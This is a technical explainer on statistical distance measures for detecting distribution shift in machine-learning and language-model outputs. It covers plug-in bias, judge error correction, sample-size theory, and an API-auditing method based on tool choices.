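# Distance measures for detecting distribution shift: L2, cosine and related metrics compared

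## Turning two batches of outputs into vectors that can be compared

Distribution shift is a change in the probabilities behind a stream of data, which may be a machine-learning model's inputs, such as photographs or questions, or its outputs. To test for a shift, an analyst takes one batch of data from before the suspected change and another from after it, reduces each to a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and measures the distance between the two vectors. Several earlier decisions get less attention than the choice of distance but can determine the result on their own, because no distance can detect a shift that leaves the vectors unchanged.

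### What can shift, and why the evidence is always a sample

Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, sorts shifts by the part of the data that changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when a cat-and-dog classifier trained where people photograph cats indoors is used where cats are mostly outdoors. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, as the share of positive COVID-19 tests did with each wave of the pandemic. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so the same input calls for a different label. Wong's example is a model of social media sentiment after a major world event.

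For a language model, the closest equivalent of concept shift is a change in the model itself, so that the same prompts produce a different distribution of responses. People who use a model through an API, the interface by which programs send it requests, cannot see such a change happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect one. Providers change their software and hardware, update a model against new jailbreaks, and may serve a quantized version (one that stores its weights at lower precision) to save money. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X was released three times with an altered system prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served a different distribution from the weights Meta had released.

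These distributions are too large to inspect in full. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of possible 250-token answers to a single prompt has more than 1,200 digits. One answer reveals little, because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Those probabilities can also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. They attribute such fluctuation to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch, and to the different GPUs that handle successive requests.

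### The language of testing

The reference batch is the baseline, and the test batch is the sample being checked for a shift. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write it for inputs as p(x) = q(x′), where p is the distribution behind the reference batch and q the one behind the test batch. Gao and colleagues write it for pairs of a prompt and a completion. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) has a slightly different null hypothesis, that the model's parameters have stayed the same. That hypothesis remains true when a new system prompt changes the responses, because the prompt doesn't alter the parameters. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference in the output distribution as a change, whatever its origin, which is a more usable definition for someone who sees only outputs.

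A test uses a distance to decide whether to report a shift. Its false-alarm rate is the chance of reporting a shift when the null hypothesis is true, and its power is the chance of reporting a shift when there is one. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate, most often at 0.05, and then look for the test with the most power. Power alone means little, since a test that always reports a shift has a power of 1. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* instead minimizes the sum of the false-alarm rate and the chance of missing a shift. A test that always reports a shift has a sum of 1, the same as a test that never reports one.

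Most distances in practice are plug-in estimates, meaning the analyst puts the observed frequencies into the formula as though they were the true probabilities. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests and nothing about it changes. Two batches of 100 responses might contain 27 and 34 refusals, a difference of 0.07 where the true difference is 0. Because a distance cannot be negative, such errors do not cancel over many repetitions. The noise level is the distance to expect between two batches from the same distribution, and an observed distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with that level. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds this check into the measurement with a null test that compares two independent samples of the same model.

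Deciding what "the same distribution" should cover takes some care. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports repeated scores from several chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For every model, responses on consecutive days differed more than two runs on the same day did, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. Given enough data, an analyst who measured the noise level within one afternoon would therefore report a shift nearly every day. The distribution would in fact have moved, but the reports would not help anyone trying to detect whether a model had been replaced.

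### Vectors that sum to 1

The simplest vector records the share of responses that fall into each of a few types. Every response must fit exactly one type, so that the shares form a probability vector, with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. For example, Kaplan's questions about self-interest offer a model some extra resource or capability, and the model either seeks it, declines it or hedges. In multiple-choice questions, the answer options already serve as the types. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) uses them to compare the answers of people and language models.

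When the data are inputs such as photographs, a classifier can sort them into classes, and the share predicted for each class forms the vector. Rabanser and colleagues build here on an earlier result by Lipton and others, which assumes that the proportions of the classes change but the photographs within each true class look as they did before. The vector of predicted shares then equals the classifier's confusion matrix, which holds the chance of each predicted label for each true class, times the vector of true shares. If that matrix is invertible, different true shares always give different predicted shares, so comparing predictions is enough. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. Rabanser and colleagues found that the approach also worked surprisingly well on shifts that break the assumption.

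A classifier of this kind normally produces a softmax output, which gives a probability for every class. The average of these outputs over a batch also sums to 1, and it retains information about confidence that the predicted labels lose. If confidence in "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on every dog photograph, the predicted labels stay the same but the averaged softmax changes. However, averaging can hide differences between batches. With two classes, a batch in which half the images are classified as dogs and half as cats, all with full confidence, has the average (0.5, 0.5). A batch in which every image gets 0.5 for each class has the same average. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the full distribution of each softmax entry between the batches.

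### Vectors that do not

A feature-rate vector lists the share of responses that have each feature. One response can refuse, apologise and cite a law, so the rates can sum to more than 1. For these three features they might be 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, which sum to 1.15. The labels usually come from classifiers or from an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each response and marks which features it has. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way at OpenAI.

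A judge can find only the features that somebody thought to ask about, but a sparse autoencoder provides a much longer list. It is a small network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a concept a person can name. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass each document through a "reader" model, which need not have written any of the text. They note which features become active anywhere in the document, then calculate the share of documents in which each feature appears. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which have descriptions. Subtracting one dataset's shares from another's and sorting by the difference gives a list of what distinguishes the two. On 1,000 chat prompts, the results suggested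 that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other frontier models, and the difference was 20 percentage points when measured by an LLM judge.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, do something similar for images, but keep the strength of each feature as well as its presence. For each feature, they make a histogram of its activation strengths in each dataset. They rank the features by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two histograms (a measure of the gap between two distributions), and use the difference in mean activation to see which dataset has more of the feature. Their benchmark is deliberately hard. For example, both datasets might consist of dog pictures, with a minority, which can be as small as 5%, that also show surfboards in one dataset and motorcycles in the other. They scored each method by how close its best proposed difference was in meaning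 to the true one. The autoencoder method averaged 0.55, while VisDiff, an earlier method that captions a random sample of the images, averaged 0.30. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the minority got rarer, as one would expect, since a random sample may miss it.

A comparison based on such features can miss a change if no feature corresponds to the concept that changed, and Flora and colleagues show several such failures. They add a second procedure that finds the images most typical of one dataset against the other and captions only those. Combining the proposals from both procedures raised the average score to 0.68. The highest-ranking features were often very broad concepts until the team discarded the half of the features that responded least cleanly to a single concept.

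Whether a vector's entries sum to 1 affects which distance measures suit it. In a probability vector, any increase is matched by an equal decrease elsewhere, so a distance can measure how much probability moved. In a feature-rate vector, one entry can rise alone, and features that detect nearly the same thing count the same change more than once. If a feature dictionary has ten entries for apologies, a change in how often the outputs apologize can be counted ten times. Formulas that assume probabilities can give invalid results on such vectors. For example, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is never negative for true distributions, but the KL divergence of the rates (0.1, 0.2) from (0.2, 0.4) is negative.

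Dividing each vector by its sum makes the entries add up to 1, but it also hides a doubling of every behaviour, because both vectors here become (1/3, 2/3). Treating each combination of features as its own category is correct but soon impractical, since 20 yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations. It usually works to give each feature its own two-entry probability vector, (rate, 1 − rate), and compare feature by feature. The rates still don't show which features occur together. If refusals and apologies each occur in half the responses, they may always coincide or never coincide.

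Mean embeddings are even less like probabilities. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, with texts of similar meaning close together, and the analyst averages the vectors. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) describes vectors of 768 numbers per response, averaged over many responses to the same query. The entries can be negative, and none of them is a rate. This is also true of the vectors in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* by Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), who generate no text. They fix N prompt-response pairs in advance and record the log probability that a model assigns to each response. Once each vector's mean is subtracted, the squared L2 distance between two models' vectors, divided by 2N, approximates the KL divergence between their response distributions,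 averaged over prompts. The approximation requires both models to be close to the distribution that the pairs came from, and the method requires access to log probabilities, which many APIs withhold.

All these reductions discard information. Rabanser and colleagues note that many inputs map to the same reduced vector, so it is always possible to construct a shift that leaves the vector unchanged, though they expect such shifts to be very rare unless someone creates them deliberately. Gao and colleagues describe two extremes. If the only feature is whether an answer passes an automatic check, the distance can stay at zero even when the model changes in every other respect. Treating every distinct completion as its own category loses nothing in principle, but small samples may contain no repeated completions, in which case two batches from the same model have no category in common.

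### Pooling prompts can hide a shift

A batch usually contains responses to many prompts, and pooling them into one vector can hide a shift. Suppose two prompts occur equally often, and the refusal rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on the first and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 on the second. The pooled vector of refusal and non-refusal rates is (0.3, 0.7) in both batches, so every distance between the pooled vectors is 0. With a separate vector for each prompt, the first prompt's vector goes from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6). The L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, and it is the same for the second prompt.

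Pooling can also make a change in the inputs look like a change in the model. Suppose the model's refusal rates stay fixed at 0.2 and 0.4 on the two prompts, but the first prompt makes up 80% of the reference batch and only 20% of the test batch. The pooled refusal rate then rises from 0.24 to 0.36 solely because the mix of prompts changed. Sending the same prompts in the same proportions in both batches removes this problem, but not the cancellation in the first example.

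Comparing only outputs to the same prompt removes both problems. Gao and colleagues define the similarity of two prompt-completion pairs as zero unless the prompts match, so their overall distance is the average of the distances for the separate prompts. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* states a separate null hypothesis for each question. Kaplan had the same problem with kinds of question rather than single prompts. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, the overall score did not change, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly did. Picking the two dimensions that happened to change would have biased the result, so Kaplan wrote new questions for them and reported only the answers to those.

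Comparing outputs prompt by prompt makes each estimate noisier. With 500 responses in one pool, an observed refusal rate near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.02. If the same 500 responses are spread over 25 prompts, each prompt has 20, and the standard error of each rate is about 0.10. Averaging the distances over prompts recovers some of the lost precision, but noise tends to inflate each distance, and averaging does not remove that bias. Pooling is reasonable when a change is likely to push all prompts in the same direction, but it fails when fine-tuning makes a model refuse some things more and others less.

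### Errors by the judge

So far the labels have been correct. An LLM judge makes mistakes of two kinds, which two numbers describe. Its sensitivity s is the share of responses with the feature that it marks as having it, and its specificity c is the share of responses without the feature that it marks as lacking it. If the true rate is r, the judge flags a share s of the r that have the feature and a share 1 − c of the 1 − r that do not:

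observed rate = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r) = (s + c − 1)·r + (1 − c)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship with the terms in a different order. If s and c are the same in both batches, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the constant 1 − c and leaves the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, this factor is 0.85. A rise in the refusal rate from 0.20 to 0.40 then appears as a rise from 0.22 to 0.39, and the L2 distance is 0.24 instead of 0.28.

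Judge errors distort ratios far more than differences. If a rare behaviour rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the same judge reports 0.0585 and then 0.0925. The fivefold increase looks like an increase of about 60% because false positives on the other 99% of responses initially far outnumber the true cases. This distortion affects any measure that uses the ratio of two probabilities.

A factor of 0.85 is realistic for a good judge on an easy task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 when deciding whether two review comments were similar, which gives a factor of 0.84. Judges in production can be much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one for customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. At a sensitivity of 0.2, even a judge with no false positives shrinks every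 measured shift to a fifth of its true size, and a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

Solving the equation for r undoes the shrinkage. This gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1), which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends with s and c estimated from human-labelled responses. The correction restores the size of a shift but not the statistical power lost to the judge's errors, because the division enlarges the sampling noise by the same factor.

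All of this assumes that the judge errs equally often on both batches. If it does, an unchanged model gives equal observed rates on average, and the errors cause no false alarms. Kaplan relies on this cancellation, except for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. The assumption can fail when the test batch comes from a model that writes differently. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.30 but the new style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The observed rate then rises from 0.305 to 0.340, and with enough data any test will report a shift even though the true rate hasn't changed.

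Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's errors can differ between two models. The judge, Mistral Large, marked each model's answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. The factor s + c − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, barely better than guessing. Fiedler also found a case in which correcting both models with the same s and c reversed the sign of the comparison and gave a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The obvious protection is to collect a few hundred human labels on each batch, not just one.

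### The running example

To compare the distances, suppose a model's responses fall into five types: a direct answer, an answer with a caveat, a clarifying question, a refusal, and an answer that invents the result of a tool the model never ran. Their reference probabilities are p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01), respectively. All the responses come from one prompt and are labeled correctly, so neither pooling across prompts nor judge error affects the comparison.

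| Response type | Reference p | After shift A | After shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2. Answer with a caveat | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3. Clarifying question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4. Refusal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5. Invented tool result | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Shift A moves 0.04 of the probability from the first type to the second, which was already common, and shift B moves the same amount from the first type to the last, which was rare. In 1,000 responses, shift A turns 250 answers with a caveat into 290, an increase of 16%, and shift B turns 10 invented results into 50. Most people running such a model would want to hear about B first. The rare type is also the hardest to estimate from a small sample. A reference batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no invented results, and the plug-in estimate of their probability is then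 exactly zero.

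## L2 distance and total variation: adding up raw differences

The simplest distances subtract one vector from the other and add up the differences. If pᵢ is the reference probability of category i and qᵢ its test probability, then:

L2 distance = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )

total variation = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Theoretical papers often use the L1 distance, which leaves out the ½, so it is twice the total variation. The ½ corrects for double counting, since any probability that moves counts once as a loss and once as a gain.

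Shifts A and B each lower the share of direct answers by 0.04 and raise one other share by 0.04. For both shifts, the L2 distance is √(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057 and the total variation is ½ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. The results are the same even though shift A adds to a common type and shift B to a rare one, because the formulas use only the differences.

### What the numbers mean

Total variation is the easier of the two to interpret. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and also the largest change in the probability of any event. After either shift, the probability of any set of response types has changed by at most 4 percentage points. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that total variation therefore limits the change in any fixed evaluation metric. If a metric scores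 each response between 0 and 1, a total variation of 0.04 means the average score can change by at most 0.04.

Total variation also determines how well someone can guess which distribution a response came from. If a response is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + ½ × total variation, by a formula that Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) give for classifiers in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*. For both shifts that probability is 52%, so a single response gives almost no evidence of which distribution it came from.

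Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, apply total variation to language models as part of banking-style risk management. They run the same prompt many times, group answers that mean the same thing, and compare each group's share before and after a change to the prompt. A group that is missing from one batch gets a share of zero there. They also allow a fixed benchmark in place of the reference batch. If the benchmark puts all its probability on the correct answer, total variation from it equals the error rate.

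To account for some outcomes mattering more than others, their framework separately assigns each outcome a loss and computes the expected loss. If an invented tool result has a loss of 10 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, shift B raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.5 and shift A leaves it unchanged. Someone has to set these losses in advance. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) instead prefers a distance based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence to both total variation and L2, because it reacts strongly when a category is missing from one dataset.

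### Noise makes the plug-in L2 too large

Let p̂ᵢ be the observed share of category i among n reference responses, and q̂ᵢ its observed share among m test responses. Both are right on average, with variances pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n and qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/m. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

E (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² = (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/m

Adding this up over all categories, and writing ‖p‖² for the sum of the squared probabilities, gives

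E ‖p̂ − q̂‖² = ‖p − q‖² + (1 − ‖p‖²)/n + (1 − ‖q‖²)/m

The last two terms are the bias, which is present even without a shift. In the running example, ‖p‖² = 0.4342. With 200 responses in each batch and no shift, the expected squared distance is 2 × (1 − 0.4342)/200 ≈ 0.0057. The root-mean-square L2 distance is therefore 0.075, which is larger than the true size of shift A. If shift A has happened, it rises only to 0.095. Noise and shift contribute equally to the squared distance at about 350 responses per batch.

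A larger reference batch helps only up to a point. With 10,000 reference responses and 200 test responses, the noise level falls from 0.075 to 0.054. Adding more reference responses would barely lower it further, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the test batch.

The number of categories has little effect on this bias in L2 distance. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the expected squared L2 error of a batch's observed shares is at most 1 divided by the batch size, however many categories there are. Total variation is much more sensitive to the number of categories. In the running example, its noise level is about 0.06 with 200 responses per batch. With 1,000 equally likely categories and 1,000 responses per batch, two batches from the same distribution have an average total variation of about 0.52, and it takes 100,000 responses per batch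 to bring that down to about 0.06. Jiao and colleagues show that the worst-case error of the plug-in L1 distance is of order √(k/n) for k categories and n responses per batch, so n must be much larger than k for the estimate to be informative.

The noise in L2 also comes mainly from the common categories. In the running example, direct answers and answers with a caveat account for 76% of the bias, and invented tool results for 2%. With 200 responses per batch, a rise of 0.04 in invented results is four times the standard error of the difference in that category, while the same rise in caveats is less than one standard error. Shift B is therefore much easier to detect than shift A when each category is compared with its own noise. L2 loses that advantage because it adds the rare category's clear signal to the common categories' large fluctuations.

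### A corrected estimate that can be negative

Since the bias has a known formula, an analyst can subtract it:

corrected squared L2 = ‖p̂ − q̂‖² − (1 − ‖p̂‖²)/(n − 1) − (1 − ‖q̂‖²)/(m − 1)

Observed shares tend to be slightly more concentrated than true ones, which makes 1 − ‖p̂‖² slightly too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 and m − 1 instead of n and m corrects this, so the estimate is exactly right on average.

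A more intuitive way to compute the same number is to count matching pairs, or "collisions", an approach that goes back to Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*. Two responses from the reference distribution fall into the same category with probability ‖p‖², two from the test distribution with probability ‖q‖², and one from each with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. The squared L2 distance is the first probability plus the second minus twice the third. The estimate is therefore the share of matching pairs within the reference batch, plus the share within the test batch, minus twice the share across the two batches. The count excludes pairing a response with itself, which would always produce a match and bias the estimate. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, use the estimator in this form.

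The corrected squared distance can be negative because it has to be right on average. When the true distance is zero, negative values must balance the positive ones that noise produces. Suppose both batches of 200 contain exactly 120, 50, 20, 8 and 2 responses of the five types. The plug-in distance is 0, but the corrected squared distance is −0.0057. A negative value means that the batches resemble each other more than two batches from the same distribution usually do. Replacing negative values with zero brings some of the bias back, so it's best to report them unchanged.

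Negative values are especially useful when the analyst averages over prompts, because averaging does not remove the plug-in bias. When nothing has changed, with 20 responses per prompt in each batch and a refusal rate of 0.3, the plug-in squared distance averages 0.042, while the corrected values average zero.

*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) gives a shorter correction that is easy to misuse. If Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the counts of category i in two batches of equal size m, the corrected estimate is Σ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / m². The estimate is unbiased if the batch sizes follow a Poisson distribution, an assumption that simplifies the proofs. With fixed batch sizes, the correction subtracts too much. The excess is negligible when there are many rare categories, but in the running example with 200 responses per batch it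 is 0.0043, more than the true squared distance of 0.0032.

For a yes-or-no test, the correction often makes no difference. A permutation test shuffles the batch labels many times to see how large the distance gets by chance. When the two batches are the same size, the corrected and uncorrected squared distances rise and fall together across shuffles, so both lead to the same decision. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) reports qualitatively the same power for the uncorrected (biased) and corrected (unbiased) versions of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a family of distances that includes squared L2. The correction matters for measuring how large a shift is or comparing batches of different sizes.

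### Many small changes at once

Because L2 squares the differences, it gives more weight to a few large ones than to many small ones. If a model's responses fall into 1,000 equally likely categories, and half of these become 50% more frequent while the other half become 50% less frequent, each category's share changes by 0.0005. The total variation is ½ × 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the probability has moved. The L2 distance is only √(1,000 × 0.0005²) ≈ 0.016, about the same as if 1.1% of the probability had moved from one category to another.

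With k categories, L2 is at most √2 times the total variation and at least 2/√k times it. L2 reaches the upper limit when probability moves only between two categories, as in shifts A and B, and the lower limit when every category changes by the same amount, up or down. Batu and colleagues warn of the extreme case, in which two distributions have no category in common. If one distribution spreads evenly over 500 categories and the other over 500 different ones, the total variation is 1, its maximum, but the L2 distance is 0.063, hardly more than the 0.057 of shift A.

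L2 can still detect such shifts, because detection depends on the size of the distance relative to its noise, and the noise also shrinks when the probability is spread out. The variance formula of Chan and colleagues implies that, without a shift, the corrected squared distance between two batches of n responses has a standard deviation of √8 × ‖p‖/n. For 1,000 equally likely categories, ‖p‖ is 0.032, so with 1,000 responses per batch the standard deviation is about 0.00009. The true squared distance in the example is 0.00025, nearly three times as large. With only two equally likely categories, the standard deviation is at least 15 times as large, and a squared distance of 0.00025 is too small to distinguish from noise.

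A normal approximation shows how much this matters for a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 80%:

| Shift | Total variation | L2 | Responses needed per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 1,000 equal categories rise by 50%, half fall by 50% | 0.25 | 0.016 | about 930 |
| 1.1% of the probability moves between two equal categories | 0.011 | 0.016 | about 31,000 |

An L2 distance of 0.016 can therefore be easy or very hard to detect, depending on how concentrated the distribution is, so no single alarm threshold works for every distribution. Kim and colleagues simulated the corrected squared distance between two batches of 100 drawn from the same uniform distribution, using 5, 100 and 10,000 categories. The shape of the distance's distribution changed markedly with each change in the number of categories.

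### How many responses a test needs

In computer science, closeness testing is the problem of deciding from samples whether two unknown distributions over k categories are identical or at least ε apart. Estimating both distributions accurately and comparing the estimates takes a number of samples proportional to k. Batu and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2000, showed that far fewer samples are enough. Their L1 test compares the common categories directly, since there cannot be many of them, and applies the collision count to the rare ones. It needs on the order of k^(2/3) · log k / ε^(8/3) samples.

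Chan and colleagues then found the best possible rates for both distances. In the table, b is an upper limit on ‖p‖² and ‖q‖², and the entries omit constant factors.

| Task | Samples needed per batch |
|---|---|
| Estimate a whole distribution to within an L1 distance of ε | k / ε² |
| Detect an L1 distance of ε | the larger of k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2) / ε² |
| Detect an L2 distance of ε | √b / ε² |

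As the number of categories, k, grows, the number of samples needed to detect an L1 shift grows more slowly than the number needed to estimate a distribution. Going from 1,000 categories to 1,000,000 multiplies the samples needed for estimation by 1,000, but it multiplies those needed to detect a large L1 shift by only 100, and a very small one by about 32. The L2 rate does not depend directly on k. If the probability is spread evenly, b equals 1/k, so a given L2 distance becomes easier to detect as k grows. The benefit is limited because a given L2 distance over more categories can represent a much larger change in total variation.

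The best test for an L1 difference, from Chan and colleagues, uses a weighted version of their corrected squared L2 distance instead of the L1 distance. It divides each category's term, (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ, by Xᵢ + Yᵢ, the total count in that category. This keeps noise in the common categories from hiding differences in the rare ones.

Later work showed that simpler procedures are just as good, up to constant factors. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) returned to the original collision count for L2. Batu and colleagues had used fresh samples to count matches between batches, which simplified the mathematics but added variance. When the test reuses the same samples for all three counts, it needs only the optimal √b/ε² samples. Kim and colleagues proved that the collision test stays optimal when a permutation test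 sets its threshold, even if the batches differ in size. The smaller batch limits what one can detect in L2, but the larger batch also matters for L1, so extra reference data can still help there.

For L1, measuring a shift takes many more samples than detecting one. With ε held constant, detecting a shift takes about k^(2/3) samples, but distinguishing a small L1 distance from a large one takes about k/log k, as Chan and colleagues note from earlier work. Jiao and colleagues built an L1 estimator that does as well with n samples as the plug-in estimator does with n · ln n. This is the best possible improvement, but the number of samples needed is still almost proportional to k. For L2, √b/ε² samples are enough both to detect a distance and to distinguish a small one from one twice as large. A team that tolerates small shifts and wants an alarm only for large ones therefore has a practical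 reason to choose L2.

These formulas can't set a sample size directly, because their constants can be enormous. For the simpler problem of comparing one batch with a known uniform distribution, the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees a correct answer three times out of four with 3,200 · √k/ε² samples. For k = 1,000 categories and an L1 distance of ε = 0.5, that is about 400,000 samples, and a real test would need far fewer. A simulation with plausible probabilities gives a better estimate. The rates do show how the required sample size grows, and *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) notes that even the optimal sample sizes can be prohibitive when ε is small.

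These tests are impractical if every possible text is its own category. Even for strings of L binary symbols, a test that sees only complete samples needs on the order of 2^(L/2) samples. Price and colleagues avoid this by using a language model's ability to continue any given prefix. If the API returns next-token probabilities, one can compute the exact probability that each of two models produces a given text. Averaging a function of the ratio of these probabilities over sampled texts estimates the total variation to within ε, using about L/ε² queries for texts of L tokens. If the API returns only sampled tokens, the number of queries rises to about L²K/ε², where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next.

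Returned probabilities are themselves noisy, so a single query is often not enough to tell a real difference from noise. Price and colleagues compared GPU routines for running the same model, repeating each query to average out the noise. With more repeats, the estimated total variation between two routines that really differed settled at a positive value. When two settings turned out to run the same routine, the estimate kept falling towards the level of a routine compared with itself.

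### AgentProv: squared L2 on tool choices

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses squared L2 to check whether an API serves the model it advertises. It compares which tools the model calls, not the text of its responses. Each of the 20 prompt templates makes a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that do the same job under different names. Models differ in which name they tend to choose. The tools appear in random order with descriptions of matched length, so that position and detail do not determine the choice. A response that calls no tool, or calls one with malformed syntax, counts as a category of its own.

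The auditor sends each of 20 templates 50 times to a trusted copy of the model and 50 times to the suspect API. The vector for each side holds the share of that side's 1,000 responses that fall into each combination of template and choice, and the test statistic is the squared L2 distance between the two vectors. A permutation test sets the threshold by shuffling the trusted and suspect labels within each template. The statistic is a sum over templates, so the auditor can see which ones contributed most. Distances from audits with different numbers of templates are not comparable, because each template's shares sum to one divided by the number of templates, which is 1/20 here.

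Wang and colleagues tested 36 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test found a difference for all 630 pairs of distinct models and for none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of completions, did equally well on both sets of comparisons. The distances also gave some indication of which models were related. For seven of the eight families with several members, the average squared distance to models from other families was 1.8 to 3.0 times the average within the family. These are plug-in values, so noise inflates both averages and probably makes the ratios too small.

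With fewer queries, the result depended heavily on how the auditor divided them. The table shows the share of the 630 pairs that the test told apart:

| Templates | 5 samples each | 10 samples each | 25 samples each | 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.67% | 66.67% | 92.70% | 97.46% |
| 10 | 60.48% | 91.90% | 98.89% | 99.84% |
| 20 | 65.56% | 94.13% | 99.84% | 100% |
| 30 | 64.44% | 95.24% | 100% | 100% |
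| 40 | 64.76% | 95.71% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 68.57% | 96.03% | 100% | 100% |

With 300 queries per model, 60 templates with 5 samples each separated 69% of the pairs, while 30 templates with 10 samples each separated 95%. The number of possible collisions explains much of this difference. Only responses to the same template can match, so each model's batch has 600 pairs of responses that could match in the first design and 1,350 in the second. This does not explain why going from 20 to 60 templates at 5 samples each gained only 3 percentage points. If all templates were equally informative, that increase should have helped considerably, so the added templates may have separated the models less well.

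Wang and colleagues made 864 comparisons of a model with itself over the whole grid, and the test raised one false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, it would have raised about 43. The test was thus much more conservative than its design required, which makes the detection rates more impressive.

Model Equality Testing, the text-based test, did much worse than AgentProv when the system prompt changed. Wang and colleagues took five small models and added one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, but AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases, and Model Equality Testing did so in 10. A single space triggered Model Equality Testing for three of the five models. AgentProv's one error came from Gemma-3-1B, which formatted its tool calls differently under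 the longest prompt.

The distribution of the model's text had changed, so those ten reports count as errors only if the null hypothesis is that the model itself is the same. AgentProv's advantage comes mainly from its choice of categories rather than from the L2 distance, since tool choices change less than wording does when the prompt changes. Model Equality Testing also uses an MMD, but its version compares completions character by character.

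Coarser categories can also hide real changes. When Wang and colleagues compared full-precision models with versions quantized to 4 bits, the text-based test detected the change in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but AgentProv detected it only in Llama. Prompts can also affect tool choices. A system prompt from a production agent framework, which asked for exactly one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools, caused false alarms for two of six models with AgentProv and four with the text-based test.

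## Cosine distance: comparing direction and ignoring length

L2 distance responds to changes in a vector's length as well as its direction. Cosine distance responds only to direction:

cosine distance = 1 − p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

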